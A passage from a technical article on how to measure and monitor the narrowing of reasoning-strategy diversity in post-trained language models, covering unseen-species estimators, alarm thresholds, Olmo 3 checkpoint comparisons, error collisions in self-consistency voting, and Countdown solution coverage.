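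A few dozen traces per problem are not enough to predict what a thousand would contain. A formula by the statisticians Good and Toulmin predicts how many new types further sampling would reveal. In its most famous use, a naturalist had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. For another two years, the formula predicts 118 − 74 + 44 − …, or 75 new species. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, show that the formula is reliable only up to a doubling of the sample. Their estimators remain reliable up to a larger multiple, which grows with the logarithm of the sample size, and they prove that no estimator can do substantially better for every distribution. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a smoothed version of the formula to knowledge that a language model has but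 has not yet expressed.

All these estimators depend heavily on f₁, the count that labelling errors distort most. If a model solves a problem the same way 16 times and the judge mistakenly labels one solution as new, the Good–Turing estimate of unseen mass is 6%. How finely the samples are grouped matters even more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped sampled pieces of text by word overlap. With a strict threshold, nearly every piece formed its own group, and the number of possible groups looked unlimited. With a looser threshold, the same data gave Chao1 totals from about 191 for one benchmark to about 550 for another.

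### What difficulty does to the score

Even with equal sample sizes, strategy counts are not comparable between problems if the model's success rates differ. Suppose a model uses the four strategies in the reference proportions whenever it succeeds, and a team counts the distinct strategies among the correct traces in 32 attempts. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the expected count is 2.1. If training raises its accuracy to 80% and leaves the proportions unchanged, the expected count is 3.9. The increase comes only from having more correct traces, but it can look like a wider search.

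A metric computed over all traces tends to move the other way because there are fewer errors. The same improvement can therefore look like a wider or narrower search, depending on which traces the team includes.

Problems also differ in how many strategies they allow. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* searched three collections for problems with at least three distinct strategies that a 4-billion-parameter model could carry out. Such problems made up 0.7% of GSM8K, 33% of the MATH training set and 49% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. A team that moved to a harder benchmark midway through training might see its strategy count rise for this reason alone. The GSM8K figure probably exaggerates the contrast, because the search discarded problems whose solutions averaged fewer than 300 tokens, and many school-level problems have short solutions.

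### Comparing each problem with itself

The simplest control is to use the same problems throughout and subtract each problem's score at the reference checkpoint from its later score. The number of strategies a problem allows affects both scores, so its effect largely cancels out. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design to study trace length, tracking how trace length and accuracy on each question change from the base model.

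This comparison leaves out anything the model lost before the reference checkpoint, for instance during SFT. In experiments on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the choice of reference checkpoint changes the conclusion. The subtraction also does not correct for a change in accuracy, which needs a separate control.

### Grouping problems by pass rate

He and colleagues call a question hard if the model answers it correctly at most 25% of the time, partially solvable up to 75%, and easy above that. In their experiments, accuracy depended on trace length almost exclusively for partially solvable questions. Averaging over all questions would have diluted this effect, and could dilute a loss of strategies in the same way. Narrowing in the Olmo 3 experiments also varied by task.

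The effect of training with more attempts per problem depends on how difficult the problems are. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, sorted training problems into easy, medium and hard by the base model's accuracy. In nine runs, they trained on each set with 4, 8 and 16 attempts per problem. More attempts lowered pass@256 after training on easy problems and raised it after training on hard ones, while on medium problems pass@256 peaked at eight attempts. Average accuracy rose slightly in all three cases, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

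Difficulty groups should stay as they were at the reference checkpoint. If they are formed again at every checkpoint, problems move from the hard group to the easy one as the model improves, and both groups' averages can change even if every problem keeps the same diversity score.

The other mistake is to use the same samples to form the groups and to measure the reference score. A problem with a true success rate of 30% has a 45% chance of yielding at most four correct answers in 16 attempts, which would put it in the hard group. If it lands there, it will usually score higher on fresh samples, as will many other problems in the group, so the group will appear to improve without any training. Drawing a separate set of samples for the grouping avoids this.

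Problems in the same group can still differ in difficulty. A hard group with solve rates from 0% to 25% includes problems that the model solves one time in four and others that it never solves. Strategies among correct traces can be counted only for problems that the model has solved at least once.

### Keeping problems that allow several strategies

On a problem with one workable strategy, the count cannot fall, and such problems dilute the average. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* removes them with a four-stage filter:

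1. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, attempts each problem 16 times. The filter drops problems that it solves less than 20% of the time and those with very short solutions.
2. GPT-5.2 proposes four different strategies for each remaining problem.
3. Qwen3-4B makes eight attempts with each strategy. A strategy survives if at least one attempt succeeds.
4. GPT-5.2 checks that the survivors are distinct, and the filter keeps problems with three or more.

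Of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, 2,469 passed. The researchers used 2,000 of them for training and the other 469 for evaluation. The distinctness check had a precision of 96% and a recall of 87% against human labels for 50 problems, so it missed real alternatives more often than it accepted false ones. The filtering cost about $110.

The filter's first stage removes the hardest problems, and its third stage makes the selection depend on what one small model can do. When the researchers replaced that model with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, they found 30 problems that the original filter had rejected even though they have several workable strategies. A team that monitors a much stronger model would need to run the filter with a model of similar strength. Otherwise, the filter would exclude the problems on which the team's model has options that a weaker one lacks.

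The filter also removes problems with two strategies, where losing just one strategy halves the count.

### Drawing equal numbers of correct samples

A team can keep accuracy from affecting the strategy count by comparing the same number of correct traces per problem at each checkpoint. Fu and colleagues did this for two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one with GRPO and the other with their own method, which adds a reward for variety among correct traces. They drew 32 traces per problem from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and kept the 441 problems on which both models had at least eight correct traces. For each problem, they randomly selected eight correct traces per model, counted the strategies, and averaged the result over 10,000 redraws.

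The GRPO model used 2.31 strategies per problem and the other model used 2.68. Their order-1 Hill numbers were 1.97 and 2.24. The researchers grouped traces by embedding distance, which can confuse wording with strategy. To limit this, they first deleted the final answers and set the distance threshold using pairs that two mathematicians had labelled without knowing which model wrote them. On held-out pairs, 88% of the matches the method found were correct, and it found 84% of the true matches. The gap of 0.37 strategies per problem shrank only to 0.31 with another embedding model and to 0.34 when they also matched the traces by length.

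The 10,000 redraws average out the luck of drawing a particular eight traces, but they add no information beyond the original 32. If the grouping stays the same across redraws, the rarefaction formula gives the same average in one step. "Correct" refers only to the final answer. In a separate check of the reasoning, about 7% of the correct traces from each model were not logically sound.

Matching excludes the 59 problems on which at least one model had fewer than eight correct traces. A problem that a model solves 10% of the time has about a 1% chance of qualifying. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* similarly requires 16 correct solutions from the base model and every trained version of its 3-billion-parameter model, which leaves 150 problems. The problems that remain are ones that all the models solve fairly often, and they may be the ones where an overseer least needs alternatives.

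The exclusion can also hide the worst outcome, in which a model abandons the only strategies that work on a problem. The model then stops producing correct traces and the problem drops out of the comparison, while the average over the remaining problems could hold steady or even rise. A team should therefore record how many problems fail to qualify at each checkpoint, and report it as a separate finding when a problem that qualified at the reference checkpoint no longer does.

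For hard problems that the model can still solve, the team can keep sampling until it has eight correct traces. That takes 80 attempts on average at a success rate of 10% and 800 at 1%. This makes the comparison fair but requires more samples, and it doesn't work for problems that the model never solves.

### Setting an alarm threshold

The studies above test whether finished models differ, but a monitoring team needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how large a fall in diversity should prompt an investigation. The procedure proposed below combines these studies' methods into such a rule. None of the research groups has tested it as an alarm.

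The idea is to find out how much the score changes when the model has not changed at all.

1. Fix the problems, prompts, temperature, top-p, length limit, judge and number of correct samples N.
2. Draw two separate batches of N correct samples per problem from the reference checkpoint. Mix the two batches, have the judge sort them without labels, and count the strategies in each.
3. Subtract the first batch's count from the second's for every problem, and average over problems. The true change is zero, so whatever remains is noise.
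4. Repeat with new batches a few dozen times, and compute the standard deviation of the averages. A threshold 2.3 standard deviations below zero gives a false alarm about 1% of the time.

The two batches must not share traces, because two random subsets of the same 20 traces will mostly overlap and make the noise look smaller than it is. Rerunning the judge on each repeat also matters, because its inconsistency is part of the noise. Judging can be inexpensive. For the multi-strategy filter, sorting up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems cost about $7 per model.

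In the four-strategy example, the count in 16 samples at the reference checkpoint has a standard deviation of 0.42. If every problem were like this one, the threshold would be a fall of 0.11 for an average over 150 problems and 0.31 for an average over 20.

The team can then check which losses would trigger the alarm. If the rarest of the four strategies disappears, the expected count for that problem falls by 0.80. But if this happens on only one problem in ten, the average falls by 0.08, which is usually too little to trigger the alarm with 150 problems. With 600 problems, the threshold is about 0.06, so the alarm will usually go off. Teams can run the same check on their own data by deleting a strategy from the reference samples and recomputing the score.

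Frequent checks need a stricter threshold. If a team tests 20 checkpoints at a false-alarm rate of 5% each, and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. At 1% each, the chance is 18%.

The threshold covers only the noise from sampling and judging on a particular set of problems. To generalize to similar problems, the team also has to account for some problems changing more than others. The usual method is a bootstrap over problems, which draws 150 problems at random with replacement from the original 150, averages their changes, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages is the confidence interval. For Fu and colleagues' gap of 0.37, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.50. Resampling individual traces as if they were independent would make the interval too narrow, because 64 traces of one problem give no information about other problems.

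Strategy counts also vary by chance between training runs. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* repeated GRPO training with three random seeds and found an average strategy count of 1.71, with a standard deviation of 0.09, against 2.30 for the base model. That drop is far larger than the spread between runs. But two runs of the same recipe can differ by about as much as the 150-problem threshold, so a drop that barely crosses the threshold in one run is not evidence against the training method.

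Finally, the threshold is valid only for the settings that produced it. If the team raises the length limit because traces have grown longer, or replaces the judge with a newer model, it has to sample and score the reference checkpoint again before making further comparisons.

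## Convergence on correct answers, convergence on wrong answers, and collapse

An alarm shows that a model's samples differ less than they did at the reference checkpoint, but not why. The model may be making fewer mistakes, repeating one mistake more consistently, or no longer using some of its correct strategies. Only the last is collapse. A diversity score over all samples combines the three, and simple algebra helps to separate them.

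### Dispersion and accuracy

Take a problem that a model solves with probability p, and draw two independent samples. Both are correct with probability p², both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and there is one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). The average distance between two samples is therefore

D = p²·D(correct, correct) + 2p(1 − p)·D(correct, wrong) + (1 − p)²·D(wrong, wrong)

Here D(correct, wrong), for example, is the average distance between a correct sample and a wrong one. Suppose the three distances are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, so correct solutions resemble one another and errors vary more. The table shows what each kind of pair contributes if accuracy rises and the distances stay the same.

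| Accuracy | Both correct | One of each | Both wrong | Total dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.275 |
| 0.95 | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.120 |

Total dispersion falls by 56%, although correct solutions are exactly as varied as before. The whole fall is error removal.

The weights also determine how much a real loss of correct strategies changes total dispersion. Suppose the distance between correct solutions halves, from 0.10 to 0.05. At an accuracy of 0.95, both solutions are correct in about 90% of pairs, and total dispersion drops by 38%. At an accuracy of 0.30, both are correct in only 9% of pairs, and the drop is 1.4%, too small to notice. Total dispersion is therefore almost useless for detecting this loss on hard problems.

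A model can even look more diverse simply because it has started to succeed. If it usually fails a problem in much the same way, D(wrong, wrong) might be 0.20 instead of 0.40. Total dispersion then rises from 0.20 at zero accuracy to 0.233 when the model solves the problem a third of the time, and falls to 0.10 at full accuracy.

The identity holds for one problem at a time, so a team can't plug in a benchmark's average accuracy. With the three distances from the first example, the average dispersion over two problems is 0.275 if the model solves each half the time, and 0.25 if it always solves one and never the other. Overall accuracy is 50% in both cases.

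### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which appeared in April 2026, compares total and correct-only diversity in real models. The researchers measured 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from three ways of training it further:

- Think (three checkpoints) imitates about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
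- Instruct (three checkpoints) starts from the first Think checkpoint and trains on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- RL-Zero (six checkpoints) applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different rewards for different checkpoints.

The 15 tasks included school mathematics, programming, news summaries, stories and questions on contested topics. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt from each checkpoint, with a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95. They scored the responses with EAD, embedding dispersion, entailment-based diversity and the Vendi score.

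The next table gives the average change in embedding dispersion at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both ended with little more than a third of the base model's dispersion. The first Instruct checkpoint's outputs were more varied than those of the Think checkpoint it started from, so training on broader data had restored some of the lost diversity. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity but improved much less. Its checkpoints solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

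On open-ended tasks, wording became more varied while meaning narrowed. For stories, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding dispersion fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A team that measured only n-grams would have reported a large gain in diversity. Part of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each story, because EAD pools the words of all the samples. In mathematics, wording narrowed too, with EAD on GSM8K falling from 0.45 to 0.32.

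These scores describe only final outputs, because the researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning traces before computing any metric. A model that tried three methods in its traces but always wrote up the same one would score as uniform. The final output for a mathematics problem usually contains a short worked solution, which gives some evidence about strategy, but the study cannot show how widely the Think models searched before writing it.

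To test whether reasoning itself caused the narrowing, the researchers ran the Think models with reasoning suppressed. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but dispersion hardly moved (0.051 with reasoning, 0.052 without). The researchers conclude that training had narrowed the model's weights and that changing the format at the time of use doesn't restore diversity. The summarisation results are less clear. Without reasoning, dispersion roughly doubled on all three tasks, but summary quality dropped sharply. Since worse outputs can also be more varied, this increase is not good evidence of recovered diversity.

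### How much of the loss was among correct outputs

Six of the tasks had automatic checks, so the researchers could measure how much of the fall in total dispersion persisted among correct outputs alone. The share was 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions; 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks; 38% on the programming test MBPP; and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test.

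The paper's scores for the final Instruct model allow the same calculation for a single checkpoint. Most of the shares are higher than those in the paper's text, especially for MBPP, but IFEval still has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest.

| Task | Total dispersion, base to Instruct | Correct-only dispersion, base to Instruct | Share of the fall that persists | Fall in correct-only dispersion |
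|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 53% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 52% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 45% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 40% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | 26% |

The last two columns measure different things, and correct outputs can lose variety even when the share is low. On HumanEval, most of the base model's dispersion came from its many failures, so their removal accounts for most of the total fall, but correct programs still became about a quarter less varied by this metric. MBPP had the largest fall among correct outputs, although its share is only the fourth largest in the table. A monitoring team should therefore report both the fall in correct-only diversity and its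 share of the total.

The identity gives a rough check on GSM8K. The final Think model solved 93% of problems, so both solutions were correct in about 86% of pairs, or slightly more. If its correct solutions had stayed as varied as the base model's, at 0.135, those pairs alone would have contributed about 0.117 to total dispersion. The actual total was 0.051, which is too low for better accuracy alone to explain.

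One weakness of the comparison is that the correct-only score includes only prompts with at least two correct outputs, and these prompts differ between checkpoints. The base model solved only 14% of HumanEval problems even with 16 attempts. Its correct-only score is therefore based on a few problems, probably easy ones with short and similar solutions, while Instruct's score covers most of the test, so the real narrowing on HumanEval could be larger than the table shows. Using the same problems and equal numbers of correct samples, as in the matched comparisons described earlier, would remove this weakness.

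Embeddings may also miss differences between programs, so the researchers compared syntax trees as well. Among correct MBPP programs, the average distance between trees fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it barely changed between the base model and Instruct (0.59 in both) and fell to 0.53 in Think. These two similar programming tests gave quite different results, so a team that used only one could easily reach the wrong conclusion about programming in general.

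### The quality-control view

Some researchers think most of the lost variety was not worth keeping. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) observes that an ideal model gives the one correct answer to a mathematics problem, not a range of incorrect ones. This is less obvious for open-ended questions, where the paper's main hypothesis is that alignment training removes only information that isn't useful.

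The paper also raises the possibility that variety moves from the set of samples into each response, since aligned models write longer responses. It uses two terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if its answers over many samples match the spread of views in a target population. It has Overton pluralism if a single response covers the whole range of reasonable answers.

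In the earlier database example, a base model might recommend only one of the three options in each response. If the trained model lists all three in every response, embedding dispersion falls, but a user who reads one response learns about more options than before. An overseer would lose nothing from this change, as long as the model can still carry out all three.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* supports both sides, to degrees that depend on the task. Its HumanEval result fits the quality-control view well. Its IFEval result does not, because most of the variety lost there was among responses that had followed the instructions.

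The disagreement is hardest to settle where no automatic check exists. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's embedding dispersion. A language model acting as judge also preferred its responses to the base model's 94% of the time. The average response had clearly improved, but some of the missing responses may have expressed reasonable minority views. Neither the dispersion score nor the win rate can distinguish losing those views from losing bad responses.

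### More distinct outputs and more duplicates

A model's valid outputs can become more repetitive while the number of distinct valid outputs still rises, because the model succeeds more often. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measure this with effective semantic diversity, which in its simplest form is the number of distinct valid outputs divided by the number of outputs sampled.

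Their main test uses 108 open-ended programming prompts. Each prompt describes the input a function will receive but not what the function should do, so many different programs are acceptable. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a value on every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same values on all of these inputs, even if their code is different. This avoids the need for a judge, but it measures variety only in what programs do, so two different sorting algorithms would count as the same program.

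The researchers drew 32 programs per prompt from Llama-family models with different kinds of training, and they report differences as effect sizes in standard deviations. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 3.19 higher than SFT-only models on validity and 2.49 higher on effective semantic diversity. They scored 2.29 lower on an embedding metric that ignored validity and 3.12 lower on semantic diversity among valid programs alone.

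An invented example shows how these results fit together. Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, and the 12 valid ones fall into nine groups, three with two programs each and six with one. After reinforcement learning, the model writes 28 valid programs that fall into 14 groups, one with 12 programs, one with four and 12 with one each.

| | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
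| Valid programs, out of 32 | 12 | 28 |
| Distinct valid programs | 9 | 14 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Share of valid pairs that are duplicates | 5% | 19% |
| Expected distinct programs among 12 valid ones | 9 | 7.1 |

The second model is better for someone who wants as many different working programs as possible from 32 attempts. But judging by the last two rows, its successful outputs are more repetitive. Those rows matter more to an overseer who wants to know whether the model's search has narrowed.

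The researchers also use a pairwise version of the metric. For programs, it gives a pair a distance of 0 if both are invalid or if both are valid and equivalent, and 1 otherwise, so a valid program and a broken one count as different. In terms of the identity, D(correct, wrong) is 1 and D(wrong, wrong) is 0. If 16 of 32 programs are valid and all 16 do the same thing, the score is 0.52. If the model then fixes the other 16 so that they do the same thing too, the score drops to zero. Some of the measured gain from training could therefore come from pairs of one valid and one invalid program. The version for creative writing avoids this problem because it multiplies the distance by the quality of both texts.

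### Effective entropy

Effective entropy, which Fu and colleagues introduced as a training objective, is another attempt to measure only useful variety. It takes the usual entropy sum over all possible outputs o and leaves out the incorrect ones:

H_eff = −Σ r(o)·P(o)·ln P(o)

Here P(o) is the probability of the output and r(o) is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Despite the restriction to correct outputs, the result still depends on accuracy. If Z is the total probability of correct outputs and H_valid is the ordinary entropy among them, then

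H_eff = Z·H_valid − Z·ln Z

The second term never exceeds 0.37, while the entropy of a long trace can be in the hundreds, so effective entropy is close to accuracy multiplied by the entropy of correct traces. Suppose the entropy of correct traces falls from 200 to 150 while accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Effective entropy then rises from about 100 to about 135, although correct traces have become less varied. If accuracy fell instead, effective entropy could decline even if correct traces stayed just as varied.

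A second problem is that the formula treats every distinct text as a separate output. Rewording the same strategy therefore adds to the entropy just as a different strategy would, and longer traces usually have higher entropy because they contain more word choices. So Fu and colleagues counted strategies in a separate experiment, with equal numbers of correct traces.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

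Wrong samples add variety that disappears when accuracy improves. They can also become more alike, which matters to anyone who treats agreement between samples as a sign of correctness.

Self-consistency voting samples a model several times and returns the most common final answer. It works when the wrong samples give different answers. If three of eight samples are correct, the correct answer wins with three votes when the five wrong samples all differ, but loses five votes to three when they all agree.

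Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index. If a problem has n wrong samples, and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

C is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples have the same answer. Six wrong samples that split four, one and one give C = 12/30, or 0.4. If the distance between two samples is 0 when their answers match and 1 when they don't, D(wrong, wrong) in the identity is 1 − C. With distances between whole traces, C does not fully determine D(wrong, wrong), because two traces can reach the same wrong answer by different routes.

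The experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each can answer with or without a reasoning trace, depending on a setting in the prompt template, so Althoubi could compare the two modes with the same weights, training data and sampling settings. Each version answered 1,171 problems eight times. Three of the five benchmarks had open-answer mathematics problems, and two were multiple choice, with four options on GPQA-Diamond and up to ten on MMLU-Pro.

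The table gives the collision index with reasoning off and on. The "same problems" columns include only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each setting.

| Benchmark | 8B, all | 8B, same problems | 32B, all | 32B, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.46 | 0.30 to 0.49 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| AIME | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
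| AMC | 0.22 to 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.59 | too few |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.77 |

Collisions rose in every comparison, and the number of distinct answers to the open mathematics problems fell. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 522 different answers without reasoning and 339 with it. On the multiple-choice tests, where the options stayed the same, wrong votes went to fewer of them. A fixed preference, such as one for option A, can't explain this change, because the weights and the prompt are the same with and without reasoning.

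The matched control matters because a reasoning model has fewer errors to measure. On MATH-500, the smaller model made at least two errors on 117 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it. Those 25 are probably the hardest, and hard problems might produce more collisions for any model. When both settings used the same problems, the increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough data, with a median of 0.124. Only four of the nine 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, so the main evidence is that all nine differences are in the same direction. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because they come from just two models.

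The collision index C can rise even when no more samples reach the same wrong answer. Suppose that without reasoning, a model answers a problem correctly twice, falls for a common trap three times and makes three unrelated slips. C is then 6/30, or 0.2. If reasoning corrects the slips but not the trap errors, the model has five correct answers and three identical wrong ones, and C rises to 1. Removing errors can therefore concentrate the remaining ones, just as it lowers total dispersion. To distinguish this from more samples making the same mistake, a team can track the most common wrong answer's share of all samples, including correct ones. In the example, that share stays at three in eight.

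### What concentrated errors do to voting

More collisions should make voting less effective, but reasoning also reduces the number of problems where the vote is in doubt. If more than half of a model's samples are correct, the vote succeeds even if all the wrong samples agree. Althoubi found that the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on, averaged over the ten comparisons. The reduction was smallest on GPQA-Diamond, where the 8-billion-parameter model's share went from 47.0% to 33.9%.

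The two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall benefit of voting. On MATH-500, across eight models from three families, voting over eight samples added 3.5 percentage points to the accuracy of non-reasoning models and 1.1 points to that of reasoning models. The reasoning models had far fewer errors to correct, and voting reduced errors by a quarter in both groups.

A more direct test uses only problems where the correct answer appeared in a minority of samples. Voting picked the correct answer on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models. The difference is in the expected direction and holds within both Qwen3 models, but it isn't statistically significant because reasoning models had few such problems.

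The Olmo 3 results show a bigger difference between models. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, removing more than half of its errors. It raised the final Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, removing about 6% of its errors. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* attributes the small gain to the similarity of Think's correct outputs. That can't be the direct cause, because voting counts only final answers, so ten identical correct solutions count the same as ten different ones. More likely, when the Think model gets a problem wrong, it fails in nearly every sample or keeps giving the same wrong answer.

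The study's algebra results also support this reading. One RL-Zero model and the Think model with reasoning suppressed both had an accuracy of about 49%, but voting raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by only 7. The RL-Zero model's correct outputs were twice as varied, but it had also found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 79% of problems, compared with 68% for the Think model, so there were more problems that voting could get right. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made nearly every model worse.

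Concentrated errors also make low agreement a less reliable warning of a wrong answer. Althoubi measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one. Outside MATH-500, this chance fell from 0.869 to 0.805 in the smaller model with reasoning on, and from 0.893 to 0.830 in the larger, so agreement was still useful but less so. Weighting votes by the model's apparent confidence was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

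In the worst case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose work Althoubi summarises, tested semantic entropy on such errors, using 15 samples per question. It scored 0.46 at distinguishing them from correct answers (on the same kind of scale, where 0.5 is chance) and 0.88 for errors on which the samples disagreed. No metric based on disagreement between final answers can flag an error on which every sample agrees, so an overseer needs an outside check, such as a test, a second model with different training or a person.

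### Reading the changes together

A team can separate most of these cases by tracking accuracy, correct-only diversity and the collision index on a fixed set of problems. Correct-only diversity should be a count of strategies in equal numbers of correct samples. The collision index can be computed only on problems with at least two wrong samples at each checkpoint, which may be scarce once accuracy is high. The table gives the most likely reading of each combination of changes, assuming the changes are larger than the noise.

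| Accuracy | Correct-only diversity | Error collision | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Steady | Error removal. Total dispersion usually falls, but the model has kept its correct strategies. |
| Up | Steady | Up | Error removal that has left mainly systematic mistakes. Agreement is weaker evidence on the problems that remain. |
| Up | Down | Steady or up | Collapse alongside a real gain in accuracy. Total dispersion alone can't separate this from error removal. |
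| Steady | Down | Steady | Collapse with no gain in accuracy to offset it. |
| Steady | Steady | Up | Convergence on particular wrong answers. Voting and agreement become less reliable. |
| Down | Down | Up | Collapse together with convergence on wrong answers. Samples may agree more while being wrong more often. |
| Down | Steady | Down | More scattered errors. Total dispersion may rise, but the search has not widened usefully. |
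| Steady or up | Up | Steady | A wider range of correct strategies. |

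## Whether missing strategies are lost or only not started

When a strategy disappears from a model's samples, the model may have become unable to carry it out, or it may still be able to but no longer start it. In the second case, the right prompt might bring the strategy back. Researchers can rarely tell which has happened from ordinary mathematics problems, because nobody has a complete list of the possible strategies. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) therefore uses Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle for which software can list every solution.

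### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

A Countdown puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target. The solver has to reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, these solutions reach 24:

- 4 × 7 + 5 − 9
- 4 × 9 − 5 − 7
- 7 × (9 − 5) − 4

Zhou and Li group solutions into families by their first number and operation. The top two solutions belong to the family "4 ×", and the last belongs to "7 ×". Their 150 test puzzles average 2.5 families each. Coverage is the share of a puzzle's solutions that appear in a set of samples, averaged over puzzles. Solutions that differ only in the order of added or multiplied terms count as one.

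A family is a cruder unit than a strategy, but it splits the chance of solving a puzzle in a particular way into two factors:

P(solve through family b) = P(start b) × P(finish correctly, given that b was started)

Suppose one model starts with "4 ×" in 40% of its samples and finishes 1% of those correctly, while another starts with "4 ×" in 1% of its samples and finishes 40% of those correctly. Both solve the puzzle this way in 0.4% of samples, so counting strategies doesn't distinguish them. Estimates of unseen strategies don't help either, because they measure how often a strategy appears, not how well the model would finish it.

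### Coverage over a training run

Zhou and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter base model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm that GRPO builds on. They drew 320 samples per puzzle at each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage in 320 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
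| Step 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Pass@1 ended far above its starting point, but coverage more than tripled and then lost two thirds of its peak value. A team that used the base model as its reference checkpoint would miss this decline, because coverage rose from 0.097 in the base model to 0.111 at the end. Zhou and Li use step 50 as the reference instead, because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs followed the required format. The base model's low coverage is therefore weak evidence of which solutions it could find.

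Coverage also peaked at step 50, so measuring from there makes the fall look as large as possible. But coverage fell at almost every later checkpoint, and it still dropped by 61% when measured from step 75. A public series of GRPO checkpoints showed the same pattern, with coverage falling from 0.467 to 0.268 while pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429.

Some of the PPO model's lost coverage came from puzzles that it stopped solving. It had solved 91 puzzles at step 50. By step 275 it had lost 33 of these and gained no new ones, and it solved none of the 33 even with 2,048 samples per puzzle. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes the same kind of loss in RLVR more generally. In the Countdown run, though, the late model gave no readable answer to any of the lost puzzles, so the loss may reflect formatting failures as well as search failures.

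The comparison is cleaner on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both checkpoints, where coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286 while pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737. Correct samples per puzzle rose from about 37 at step 50 to about 236 at step 275, which should have raised coverage. Error removal can't explain the fall, because coverage counts only correct solutions.

Bad luck in sampling can't explain the missing families either. Zhou and Li drew 1,024 samples per puzzle from the late model and split them in half. Of the 337 families missing from the first half, 336 were also missing from the second.

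### Supplying the first step

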